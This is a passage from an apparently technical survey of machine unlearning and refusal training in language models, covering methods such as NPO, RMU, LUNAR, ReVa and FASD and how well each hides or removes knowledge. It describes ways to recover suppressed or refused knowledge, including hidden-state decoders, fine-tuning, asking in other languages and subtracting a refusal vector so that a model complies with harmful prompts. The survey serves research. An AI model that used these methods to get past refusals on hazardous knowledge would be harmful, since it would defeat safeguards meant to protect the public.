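| Original model | 71.1% | 5.9% | 94.1% | 5.6% |
| IDK+AP | 70.7% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 5.3% |
| GradDiff | 27.8% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Picking at random among four options gives 25% accuracy. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. By that estimate, the original model could answer 61.5% of the questions without guessing and the refusal-trained one 60.9%, so the training had removed practically nothing. It hadn't produced many lasting refusals either, since the trained model refused slightly less often than the original after the follow-up question.

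By contrast, the NPO and GradDiff models do little better than guessing, yet they almost never respond that they don't know. Part of their low accuracy comes from general damage, since NPO's MMLU score also fell from 63.8 to 50.6. Still, the table shows that refusal and loss of knowledge can each occur without the other.

The follow-up question is a weaker test of knowledge than the multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues also trained a Zephyr model to refuse after RMU had removed most of its ability to answer. It refused 63% of the open questions, but kept refusing after the follow-up in only 41% of those cases. A model can evidently abandon a refusal even when it has little knowledge left, so RR2R measures how reliable refusals are rather than how much the model still knows.

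The follow-up question also doesn't match the refusals used for training. Those refusals stated a policy, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." The follow-up asks whether the model is sure that it doesn't know, and the scoring counts "No" as a failure. But "No" is the true answer for a model that knows the information and declines to give it, so some of IDK+AP's failures may be honest replies. The multiple-choice accuracy doesn't have this problem.

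Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. A model might pick the last option regardless of its content, so as a control they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California."

| Version | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| IDK+AP | 9.8% | 1.9% |
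| SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% |

NPO chose the last option regardless of its content, so without the control it would have looked like the most candid model in the table. When the researchers shuffled the options in a test on Zephyr, NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The refusal-trained model in the table chose "I don't know" less often than the original did. It had learned to decline open questions, but this didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions, just as refusals on RWKU hadn't carried over to fill-in-the-blank sentences.

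These results are strong evidence against plain supervised refusal training, but they don't show that every refusal method fails, since JensUn++ also trains a refusal and left almost no facts recoverable. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how many phrasings of each question a test includes. When Singh and colleagues applied their strict test with 15 paraphrases of each question, accuracy on the forget set rose by up to 43% compared with asking once.

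### Traces in the hidden states

Multiple-choice questions can also miss knowledge, because they still depend on the model's output. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits, and with them the next token. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a fact can be present in this hidden state without affecting the output.

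The reason is that adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two tokens with logits of 5 and 4. If the hidden state encodes a fact along a direction that raises or lowers all the logits together, the output won't reveal it. In their notation, S is the fact, R the hidden state, C the text so far and Z the next token, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under some simplifying assumptions,

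$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The quantity $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden state along the chosen direction for a given fact. $N(\mu_S)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ both measure how much that position varies between facts, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of random noise along the same direction. The number ε limits how much a step in that direction changes the logits relative to one another. If ε is zero, the output carries no information about the fact, but the lower bound for the hidden state is unchanged because it doesn't contain ε. This proves that hidden knowledge is possible, but not that unlearned models have it.

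To find out, the researchers trained a new decoder for each layer to produce the answer directly from that layer's hidden states. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the rest. One question about the BBC articles in MUSE is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. An NPO model answered 2004 and a SimNPO model answered 2000, but decoders attached to a layer near the end of each model produced 2005.

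RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions more than NPO and SimNPO did, to 31.2% compared with 42.5% and 41.6%. Yet the decoders recovered substantially more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two. A low multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, though a high score is still strong evidence that it remains.

The decoder results may overestimate what the models retain. TOFU's twenty-author set has 400 questions, so a decoder trains on about 320 answers and is tested on other questions about the same authors. It could learn an author's country or profession from the training answers and use it in the test. The paper compares the unlearned models with the original one. A model retrained without the forget set would be a better baseline, because anything a decoder got right on that model would have to come from the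 decoder's own training or from guessing.

All the methods in this experiment are suppression methods or work on internal activations. For refusals, the closest evidence comes from Xiang and colleagues, who used DPO with "I don't know" answers. They compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B before and after unlearning. The states stayed closely aligned through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones, where the model prepares its output. This fits the idea that the training changes the model's output more than its stored knowledge.

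A second experiment supports this more directly. The researchers trained another copy of the model to unlearn different authors, measured the average change in its hidden states, and reversed that change in the original unlearned model. This restored about half of the lost performance on Qwen and about 90% on Gemma 2, although the measured change contained no information about the forgotten authors. Random changes of the same size restored much less. The recovery figures are upper estimates because the researchers used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the reversal. Gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results, which suggests that suppression is about as shallow as refusal in this respect.

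### Asking in another language

If unlearning removed a fact, the model should be unable to state it in any language. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in one language, trained it to refuse in the same or another language, and then asked about the forgotten authors. For questions in the language used for teaching, the table shows the score for correct answers before unlearning and the change afterwards, by the language of the refusal training.

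| Taught and asked in | Before | Refusals in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Training a model to refuse works well in the language used for that training but transfers poorly to other languages. A model that learned the facts in Chinese and learned to refuse in English still answered in Chinese as well as before. English refusals transferred better than refusals in other languages, especially to German and Turkish, which use the same alphabet as English.

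The effect on Turkish is surprising because the model taught in Turkish could hardly answer in English to begin with, scoring 11. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model understands questions in different languages in much the same way internally but has trouble putting the answer into a language in which it didn't learn the fact. Before unlearning, a model taught in English scored 11 on questions in German, but its score rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English.

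This also makes the reverse case hard to test. When a model learned the facts and the refusals in English, its scores in the other four languages fell from between 10 and 15 to between 4 and 10. The scores were already so low that the drop is weak evidence of whether English refusals protect against questions in German.

Making a model forget a real person is different because the model was probably trained on text about that person in several languages. The safest approach is to include every language users are likely to use in the unlearning data, although Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ withstood questions in French and Spanish without training data in either language.

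### Training the model again

Developers often fine-tune a deployed model further for reasons unrelated to unlearning. If the knowledge is still in the weights, this fine-tuning can bring it back, even when the new data has nothing to do with the forgotten topic. Researchers call this benign relearning.

A little fine-tuning can undo the effect of suppression methods such as NPO and SimNPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B on a small part of the forget set, then tested how closely each could reproduce BBC articles. The original model scored 56.3. NPO had reduced this to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning brought it back to 41.5. SimNPO's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, well above the original, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model some of the text again. The effect was smaller on TOFU, where NPO's score rose only from 18.6 to 20.4.

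Asking a question repeatedly can be enough to recover the information, even without further training. When the same researchers sampled 64 answers to each question about the news articles, the leakage score was 90.9 for the model trained with NPO and 96.4 for the original model.

The best evidence that a refusal can last comes from JensUn. Singh and colleagues used this method for 400 steps to make a model unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated topics or on the retain set. Little of the forgotten information came back, and they report that no other method they tested was as resistant. Rounding the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which can undo some kinds of unlearning, also revealed little or nothing.

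They also fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set and asked about the rest. Of these tests, this is the strongest check for masked knowledge, because if the model had only learned to refuse, practice at answering some questions should have weakened the refusal and exposed the other answers. The fine-tuning revealed little or none of the held-out knowledge. The facts may still leave traces in the hidden states, but it looks doubtful that this method of refusal training only hides knowledge.

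### When controlling the output is enough

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of certain training data on a model's parameters, from output suppression, which aims to keep certain content out of the model's replies. It argues that treating the two as interchangeable, as people often do, leads to confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. A developer who receives a removal request has to know which of the two it calls for.

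Suppressing a model's answers does not guarantee that the underlying knowledge is removed, or vice versa. A filter blocks output but leaves the model's knowledge intact. Conversely, if a developer deleted every Harry Potter book from the training data and retrained, the new model could still describe the plot from reviews and fan sites. Someone who wants the model to stop discussing the plot needs suppression even after the books' influence has been completely removed.

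Researchers disagree about what the law demands. Singh and colleagues read the right to be forgotten as requiring that nobody can recover the information at all, so their test is strict. Bae and colleagues think unlearning should above all stop the model from giving out flagged information, and do so quickly. These are computer scientists' views, not legal rulings. If the law treats the weights themselves as a store of personal data, a filter would leave that data in place, and so would a refusal that only masks the knowledge.

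Refusal is enough in practice for some aims. If a chatbot runs on the company's own servers and reliably refuses questions about the private individual described by Maini and colleagues, that person has what they asked for. Refusal can also satisfy a publisher who objects to a model reproducing a novel, provided the model also refuses to continue a passage. The fill-in-the-blank results suggest that plain refusal training on questions and answers may not teach it to do so.

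Hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights is the hardest case. Users can retrain the model or change its activations, and someone who tries to extract withheld knowledge can often get past both refusals and suppression. Refusal therefore offers little protection in this case unless the model no longer has the knowledge.

A developer who runs the model on company servers and only needs to suppress answers also has to consider a filter, which is faster and does less harm to other answers, according to Bae and colleagues' figures. With either method, the wording of the refusal should match what the developer has done. CURaTE's list of refusals includes "I don't know", which is false if the model behind the filter still has the information.

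## Methods that remove knowledge and train the refusal

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim both to remove knowledge from a model and to train it to respond that it lacks that knowledge. Plain refusal training can leave the knowledge in place, and suppression can remove it without training the response. Some of the combined methods operate on the probabilities of answers and others on the activations inside the model. They also differ in whether the removal or the refusal training comes first.

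### Three conditions for honest ignorance

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen and colleagues turn honest ignorance into three conditions that researchers can test:

- When the model has to pick an option and may not refuse, its ranking of the options gives no clue to the true answer, which should come neither consistently first nor consistently last.
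- The model declines questions about the forgotten material but not other questions.
- It performs as well as before on everything else.

Ruling out last place as well as first matters because a true answer that usually ranks last is easy to recover. If a model has no knowledge about a four-option question, the true answer should land in each rank about a quarter of the time. If unlearning instead pushes the true answer to the bottom on 80% of questions, the model's accuracy may be close to zero, which looks like excellent forgetting, but anyone who picks the least probable option will be right 80% of the time.

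A milder bias also reveals information about the true answer. If the model ranks the true answer first on only 5% of four-option questions, an attacker can discard the model's top choice, guess among the other three, and be right 31.7% of the time instead of 25%. Suppression methods run this risk because they can make an answer much less likely than it would be in a model that never learned it.

### Flattening the options

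DF-MCQ, Sun and colleagues' method, trains on multiple-choice questions and contains no refusals at all. The researchers had the original model write 20 passages about a person, then had a language model turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody needs to mark the correct options, since the training flattens whatever preference the model has. The loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c\mid x_i)\,\|\,U(c)\big]+\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c\mid x_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}}(c\mid x_j)\big]$$

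Here $P_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability of option $c$, and $U$ gives every option the same probability. The first sum covers questions about the person to be forgotten. The second covers questions about other celebrities and keeps the model's choices on them close to the original.

With $C$ options, each term in the first sum equals $\log C$ minus the entropy of the model's choice, so lowering the loss raises the model's uncertainty. Suppose a question asks where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born and offers four options:

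| State of the model | Rantzau (true) | Vienna | Berlin | Geneva | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| True answer pushed to the bottom | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| After successful training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

In the middle row, the DF-MCQ loss would raise the probability of Rantzau again, whereas the NPO loss would keep lowering it. DF-MCQ's objective therefore includes the first condition of honest ignorance.

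This training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse 92.72% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget. When asked what position Wattenbach held in Berlin, it replied that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 88.17%, but the researchers had to train more parameters to get this result.

The model practises only choosing letters, so its refusals need explaining. Sun and colleagues note that the option letters take up nearly all of the probability on a multiple-choice question, so flattening their probabilities flattens the whole output distribution. They argue that the easiest way for the model to do this on hundreds of questions is to lose the association between the person and the facts. A chat model that has lost this association can then give the reply it already gives about unfamiliar people. If this is right, the method depends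 on earlier training that taught the model to admit ignorance, and a model that normally guesses about unfamiliar people would probably guess here too.

But the refusals were only partly a by-product, because the researchers selected for them when they chose the learning rate. At the end of each training epoch, they asked the model to write a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that the model replied that it had no information. The 92.72% still shows that the refusals carried over from that request to specific questions. It doesn't show that flattening usually leads to refusal, and the paper doesn't report refusal rates for the learning rates that the researchers rejected.

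The flattening also spread a little to neighbouring facts. The model could still output Rantzau's location, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about neighbouring facts from the same Wikipedia articles fell from 76.7% to 63.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training only on multiple-choice questions.

### A direction for refusal

Other methods work on activations, such as the hidden states that each layer passes on. Researchers often treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on where this point lies along one direction.

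Researchers usually find such a direction by recording the activations at one layer for many harmful prompts, which the model refuses, and many harmless ones, which it answers. They then subtract the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. In a toy model with two dimensions, if the averages were (4, 1) for the refused prompts and (1, 1) for the answered ones, the refusal vector would be (3, 0). Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model processes a harmful prompt tends to make it comply, and adding it during a harmless prompt tends to make it refuse. Changing activations this way while a model runs is called activation steering.

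Chen and colleagues tested whether steering alone would produce honest ignorance. They first taught Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, about invented people. They then asked it each of 32 questions with pictures twice, once telling it to answer accurately and once telling it that the person was unknown and that it must reply "I don't know." They averaged the difference between the activations under the two instructions to get a refusal vector, which they added at the model's last layer.

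With this vector, the model replied "I don't know" to 92.5% of 120 multiple-choice questions and got none right. When the researchers required it to choose an option, it was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% without steering and 25% for guessing. The vector masked the model's knowledge, as one would expect from a change at the last layer, when nearly all of the processing is done.

### LUNAR: training the shift into the weights

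Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, train a model to make a similar shift by itself whenever it processes a forget-set question. They first collect reference prompts that the model already declines. These can be harmful requests, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. The vector is the difference between two averages:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a_0(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[a_0(x)\big]$$

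Here $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for input $x$ at the output of one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that researchers have linked to factual knowledge. *TULIP* (2026), which describes the method compactly, writes the training loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)-c\,r\big\|_2+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\big\|_2$$

The first term moves forget-set activations toward the region where the model refuses, and the number $c$ sets how far they move. The second term keeps retain-set activations where they were.

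In its basic form, LUNAR changes only one weight matrix, the last one in the MLP. This matrix maps the MLP's inner activations linearly to its output, so finding the best weights is a regression problem with an exact solution. Shen and colleagues use gradient training instead, because computing the exact solution requires inverting a very large matrix.

They choose the layer by trying several and comparing the replies. The best layer produces replies close in meaning to an apology for not having the information, and far from refusals that give unrelated reasons, such as the request being dangerous. Without this check, harmful reference prompts could teach the model to treat a question about a contract as unethical.

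One of the test sets Shen and colleagues used, PISTOL, consists of invented contracts between invented companies. When they asked Llama-2-7B for the effective date of one contract, the NPO version made up a date, while the LUNAR version replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. Their deviation score combines forgetting and retention, and is zero when a model's replies share no words with the answers it should forget and fully match those it should retain. LUNAR scored 7.8, compared with 22.8 for DPO and 39.8 for NPO. On TOFU, LUNAR only slightly outperformed DPO with Llama-2-7B, scoring 14.9 against 15.2, partly because its refusals repeat words from the question.

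A model retrained without the contracts scored 34.1, much worse than LUNAR, because it also guessed dates. Shen and colleagues describe a retrained model as one that openly states that it can't answer, but their own didn't. LUNAR's score therefore reflects how well it refuses rather than how closely it matches a retrained model.

It is less clear whether LUNAR removes any knowledge. If two forget-set questions start with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, their targets are $a_1+r$ and $a_2+r$, so the difference between them is unchanged. A perfect shift therefore preserves any information at that point in the model that distinguishes one contract from another, although later layers may no longer use it.

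Shen and colleagues tried to undo the unlearning by subtracting the vector from the activations. This recovered nothing from Llama or Gemma, but on Qwen2-7B the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the forgotten answers, rose from 0.012 to 0.160. They suspect that training never matches its target exactly, so subtracting the vector doesn't restore the original activations. Skipping the altered layers raised Llama's score only from 0.007 to 0.117. LUNAR seems harder to reverse than plain steering in these tests, but they all used open-ended replies, and Shen and colleagues don't report a multiple-choice test.

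The method also needs a model that can already refuse. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning often makes models worse at admitting ignorance, so harmful prompts worked better as references for facts learned in fine-tuning. For facts from a model's original training, both kinds of reference prompt worked equally well.

### RMU and ReVa: removal first

RMU also moves activations, but toward a meaningless target. In the form that Gu and colleagues give, its forget loss is

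$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t;x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $L(x)$ is the number of tokens, and $u$ is a random direction. Another term preserves the activations on ordinary text. Unlike LUNAR, RMU gives every forget-set token the same target. If training succeeded completely, the chosen layer would produce identical activations for a text about anthrax and a text about smallpox, so later layers could not distinguish them. Activations in earlier layers can still differ, which may be why trained decoders recovered so much from RMU models.

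RMU doesn't teach the model to decline. An RMU version of Zephyr-7B made up a description when asked about the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx. It refused 1.4% of open questions about hazardous biology, slightly fewer than the 1.9% that the original model refused.

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, adds the refusal in a second step. They wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. They put these questions to the RMU model with an instruction to admit uncertainty, and averaged its activations just before it began to reply to get a refusal vector $r$. They then trained the model again with RMU's loss, replacing the random direction $u$ with $r$ and changing only one matrix in layer 18. On two graphics cards, ReVa took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for supervised refusal training.

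The table shows how often each version refused an open question, and how often it both refused and stood by its refusal when asked whether it was sure. BLUR is an extension of RMU designed to preserve other abilities better.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Refused | Refused and stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then supervised refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
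| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

After RMU and ReVa, the model answered 30.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 64.7% for the original model and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. For most of these questions, then, a refusal saying that the ReVa model doesn't know the answer would be true. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one point.

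The model refuses less often as the user keeps asking. In a longer test with RMU and ReVa, the refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the later replies were correct, so the model may have been revealing leftover knowledge or making things up. The refusals also don't carry over to multiple-choice questions, where the model chose an "I don't know" option 3% or 7% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

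When the researchers skipped RMU and applied ReVa directly to the original model, the model refused only 2.4% of open questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that aligning a model with a refusal vector before removing the knowledge produces only superficial refusals, but these figures show almost no effect at all. LUNAR produced refusals in models that still had their knowledge, so removing it first isn't always necessary. The difference may be because LUNAR trains on the questions themselves, while ReVa trains on biomedical texts and its refusals have to generalize to questions.

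### FASD: both at once

In Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), Chen and colleagues remove knowledge and train the refusal together. The method has three parts, which they call channels, and all three rely on a frozen copy of the original model.

The knowledge channel makes the answer less likely. It applies the NPO loss token by token, but only to the tokens that state the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", these are the tokens of "Jasper Norwood", so the loss doesn't damage the rest of the sentence. If $\rho_t$ is the log-probability of such a token minus its log-probability under the frozen copy, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of these tokens, the loss is

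$$L_{\text{span}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_{t\in \mathcal{S}}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t)\right]$$

With β = 0.4, the weight on a token's gradient falls from 1 to 0.27 by the time the token's probability has dropped a hundredfold. The loss always uses the reference sentence, so even after the model has learned to refuse, it keeps lowering the probability of the fact in the original answer, which plain refusal training does not target.

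The behaviour channel teaches the refusal by self-distillation, in which a model learns from another copy of itself. The model in training, the student, writes eight replies to each forget-set question. The teacher is a frozen copy whose prompt says that it has no information about the person, must not guess and should reply only that it doesn't know. At every position in the student's reply, the teacher computes next-token probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The student does not receive the teacher's prompt, so it has to learn to behave as if it had.

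Because the student writes the replies, the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes, including those in replies that have already begun to reveal the answer. But if the student has written "The person's name is Jasper", the teacher tends to complete the name despite its prompt, which would teach the answer back to the student.

Chen and colleagues therefore mask the answer in the teacher's probabilities. They always mask the first token of the name, and mask a later token only if the reply so far matches the start of the name. They then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that after "The person's name is", the teacher gives "Jasper" 0.30, "unknown" 0.42 and "not" 0.28. After masking and rescaling, the student learns from probabilities of 0 for "Jasper", 0.60 for "unknown" and 0.40 for "not".

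The retain channel works the same way, except that the teacher's prompt contains the correct answer and nothing is masked. Training uses four retain examples for every forget example.

### What FASD achieved

The researchers tested FASD on MLLMU-Bench, whose invented people have portraits as well as biographies. They first taught three models about all the people, then had them forget 5% of them. The test split asks about the same people with reworded questions and altered images. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning:

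| Measure | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, forget set | 49.2% → 1.7% | 61.7% → 5.0% | 51.7% → 19.2% |
| Multiple choice, test split | 49.2% → 7.5% | 60.8% → 40.0% | 41.7% → 35.8% |
| Multiple choice, retain set | 42.2% → 44.0% | 59.8% → 62.3% | 46.3% → 42.2% |
| Open questions, forget set (ROUGE-L) | 0.597 → 0.000 | 0.613 → 0.080 | 0.573 → 0.000 |
| Open questions, test split (ROUGE-L) | 0.319 → 0.348 | 0.354 → 0.329 | 0.227 → 0.203 |

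The results are excellent on the forget set, and the models lost little or nothing on the people they were meant to remember. The results are much worse on the test split, where the 8B model still chose the right option 40% of the time, well above chance, and LLaVA's accuracy fell by only six points.

The results on the open questions are worse. Refusals score near zero on ROUGE-L, but scores on the test split barely changed, and the 4B model's even rose, so the models must have kept giving ordinary answers, whether right or wrong, to most of these questions. A judge model gave FASD's refusals nearly perfect marks, but it scored only 50 replies to forget-set questions.

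When Chen and colleagues had another model rephrase the forget-set questions but kept the original images, the 8B model's accuracy stayed at 3.9%, so the new wording probably isn't the main cause. The altered images may matter more. If so, the models had partly learned to refuse in response to certain photographs rather than certain people.

CUSE, a related method by Ding and colleagues, reportedly generalizes better. It also distils from a prompted copy of the original model but has no separate suppression loss. Instead, it gives more weight to tokens that become less likely when the researchers replace the person's face or name. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its accuracy was 11.2% on the forget set and 14.4% on the test split, and its ROUGE-L score on the test split's open questions fell from 0.289 to 0.009. When the student trained on fixed replies instead of its own, forget-set accuracy fell only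 from the original 59.2% to 57.0%, so the method depends on the student learning from its own replies. But Ding and colleagues report no test that rules out refusal, so the model could still have the knowledge despite its low accuracy.

Both papers compare their methods with ASRU, which Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built by combining activation steering with reinforcement learning. In its published figures, ASRU lowered the 8B model's forget accuracy from 55.0% to 30.8% and its test accuracy from 62.5% to 45.0%. The judge rated its refusals 2.98 out of 5, against 4.42 for FASD. Chen and colleagues quote these figures rather than running ASRU, and the starting models differed, so small differences in scores mean little.

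### Is 1.67% too low?

The 4B model got two of 120 forget-set questions right (1.67%), while guessing would get about 30 right. By the first condition of honest ignorance, this could mean that training pushed the true answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, but it could also reflect refusals, which the model was free to give and which counted as wrong answers. A model that refuses nearly everything will score near zero whatever it knows, so the score doesn't show how this model ranks the options.

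To find out, the researchers required the 8B model to choose an option on each of the 120 questions and noted where the true answer ranked:

| Rank of the true answer | Before unlearning | After FASD | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 19 | 30 |
| Second | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| Third | 11 | 36 | 30 |
| Last | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The true answer clearly isn't consistently ranked last. A chi-square test of all four ranks against an even split gave a p-value of 0.09, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining imbalance can't be exploited. But this test checks for any imbalance, so it is less sensitive to the main concern with a suppression loss, that the true answer ranks first too rarely. It ranked first 19 times, and by a simple binomial calculation, a guessing model would put it first that rarely only about 1% of the time. The model may therefore still avoid the true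 answer slightly, but an attacker gains little from this, since discarding the top option and guessing among the rest is right 28.1% of the time.

In a more reassuring second check, the researchers asked every question four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and average accuracy was 27.7%. Much of the imbalance in the first test may therefore have come from the order of the options. However, with 120 questions, any accuracy between about 17% and 33% is compatible with guessing, so the check could miss a modest amount of leftover knowledge.

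The rank test is therefore evidence of honest ignorance for only one model on one set of questions. It doesn't cover the 4B model that produced the 1.67% figure, LLaVA, or the test split, where the 8B model answered correctly 40% of the time even though it could refuse.

### Which comes first

Chen and colleagues also left out parts of FASD one at a time on the 8B model. The refusal score is the judge's rating out of 5.

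| Version | Correct, may refuse | Correct, must choose | Refusal score | Correct on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7% | 64.2% | | 59.8% |
| Full FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% |
| Without the knowledge channel | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% |
| Without the behaviour channel | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% |
| Without masking | 16.7% | 21.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% |
| Without the retain channel | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% |

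The paper presents the knowledge channel as the part that removes the fact and the behaviour channel as the part that teaches the refusal, but its results don't separate the two roles so clearly. Suppression alone lowered forced-choice accuracy by only 6 points, refusal training alone by 14, and the two together by 48. Each loss seems to depend on the other, although the paper doesn't explain why, and each result probably comes from a single run.

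The paper also marks lower forced-choice accuracy as better, which conflicts with its first condition. By that condition, the version without masking did slightly better than full FASD, because 21.7% is closer to chance than 15.8%. The difference is only seven questions, and masking improved accuracy on the retain set.

When a model is trained on suppression and refusal together, the refusal can't hide an intact answer, because the suppression loss works on the answer directly. The model is also less likely to invent replies than with suppression alone, because the refusal loss supplies one. However, the combined training is laborious. It uses eight sampled replies for each forget question and took 9,525 training steps for the 8B model, while ReVa needed at most 150.

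Removing the knowledge first makes the result easier to check, because a developer can measure what the model still knows before training it to refuse. The developer can then truthfully say that the model lacks the information. DF-MCQ may need no refusal training if the model already says so when it doesn't know a person. But a model may invent answers after removal alone, so this order relies on the refusal training that follows. After the same RMU training, models trained with ReVa kept refusing when asked a follow-up question far more often than models given supervised refusal training.

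Training the refusal first is the least promising order for removing knowledge. Once a model refuses reliably, a loss that rewards only refusal changes the model little, and LUNAR's loss never measures whether the answer is still available. LUNAR is quick and produces good refusals, which may be enough for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers.

The evidence doesn't yet favour either of the other two orders. DF-MCQ, ReVa and FASD all brought forced-choice accuracy close to chance, but with different models, facts and tests. Only FASD was also checked for true answers at the bottom of the ranking, and its refusals largely failed to carry over to altered images and reworded questions about the same people.

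## Refusal in models that reason before answering

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes its reasoning between special markers before giving its final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. A refusal target that covers only the answer does not specify what the model should write in the trace.

A model that reasons before answering can reveal a forgotten fact in two additional ways. It may state the fact in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, or it may reconstruct the fact from related knowledge it was supposed to keep. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) includes a trace in which an ordinary reasoning model works out when Daniel Defoe was born. The model starts from *Robinson Crusoe*, places his birth in the seventeenth century, considers 1620, 1660 and 1670, and settles on 1660. Training that only makes "1660" unlikely right after the question would leave all these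 intermediate steps in place.

### How R-TOFU adds reasoning to TOFU

TOFU's question-answer pairs about invented authors contain no reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added traces that resemble what a reasoning model would write:

1. They listed 200 well-known real authors, and GPT-4o rewrote TOFU's 4,000 questions to be about them.
2. DeepSeek-R1 answered the rewritten questions, which produced traces of a model recalling real facts.
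3. GPT-4o wrote a trace for each original question, using the DeepSeek trace as a model of style and the known answer as the destination.

One question is which award the invented author Xin Lee Williams received for *The City That Crumbled*. The trace contains a mention of the Northern Star Award, followed by a check that confirms it. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that imitates R1's reasoning, on all the traces and answers.

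### Three places to put the refusal

Yoon and colleagues compared three refusal targets, which they named after "I don't know" (IDK). For the question about Williams, they look like this:

| Target | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | The original trace, which names the Northern Star Award | A refusal |
| Direct IDK | "I apologize, but I don't know that." | "That hasn't been included in my training data." |
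| Reasoned IDK | Several paragraphs of puzzling over the question, including "I'm not sure who that is" | "That hasn't been included in my training data." |

With Answer IDK, the loss ignores the reasoning, so the model learns to refuse after a trace that has already given the fact away. The results for two forgotten authors show the consequence:

| Target | Utility | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Average |
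|---|---|---|---|---|
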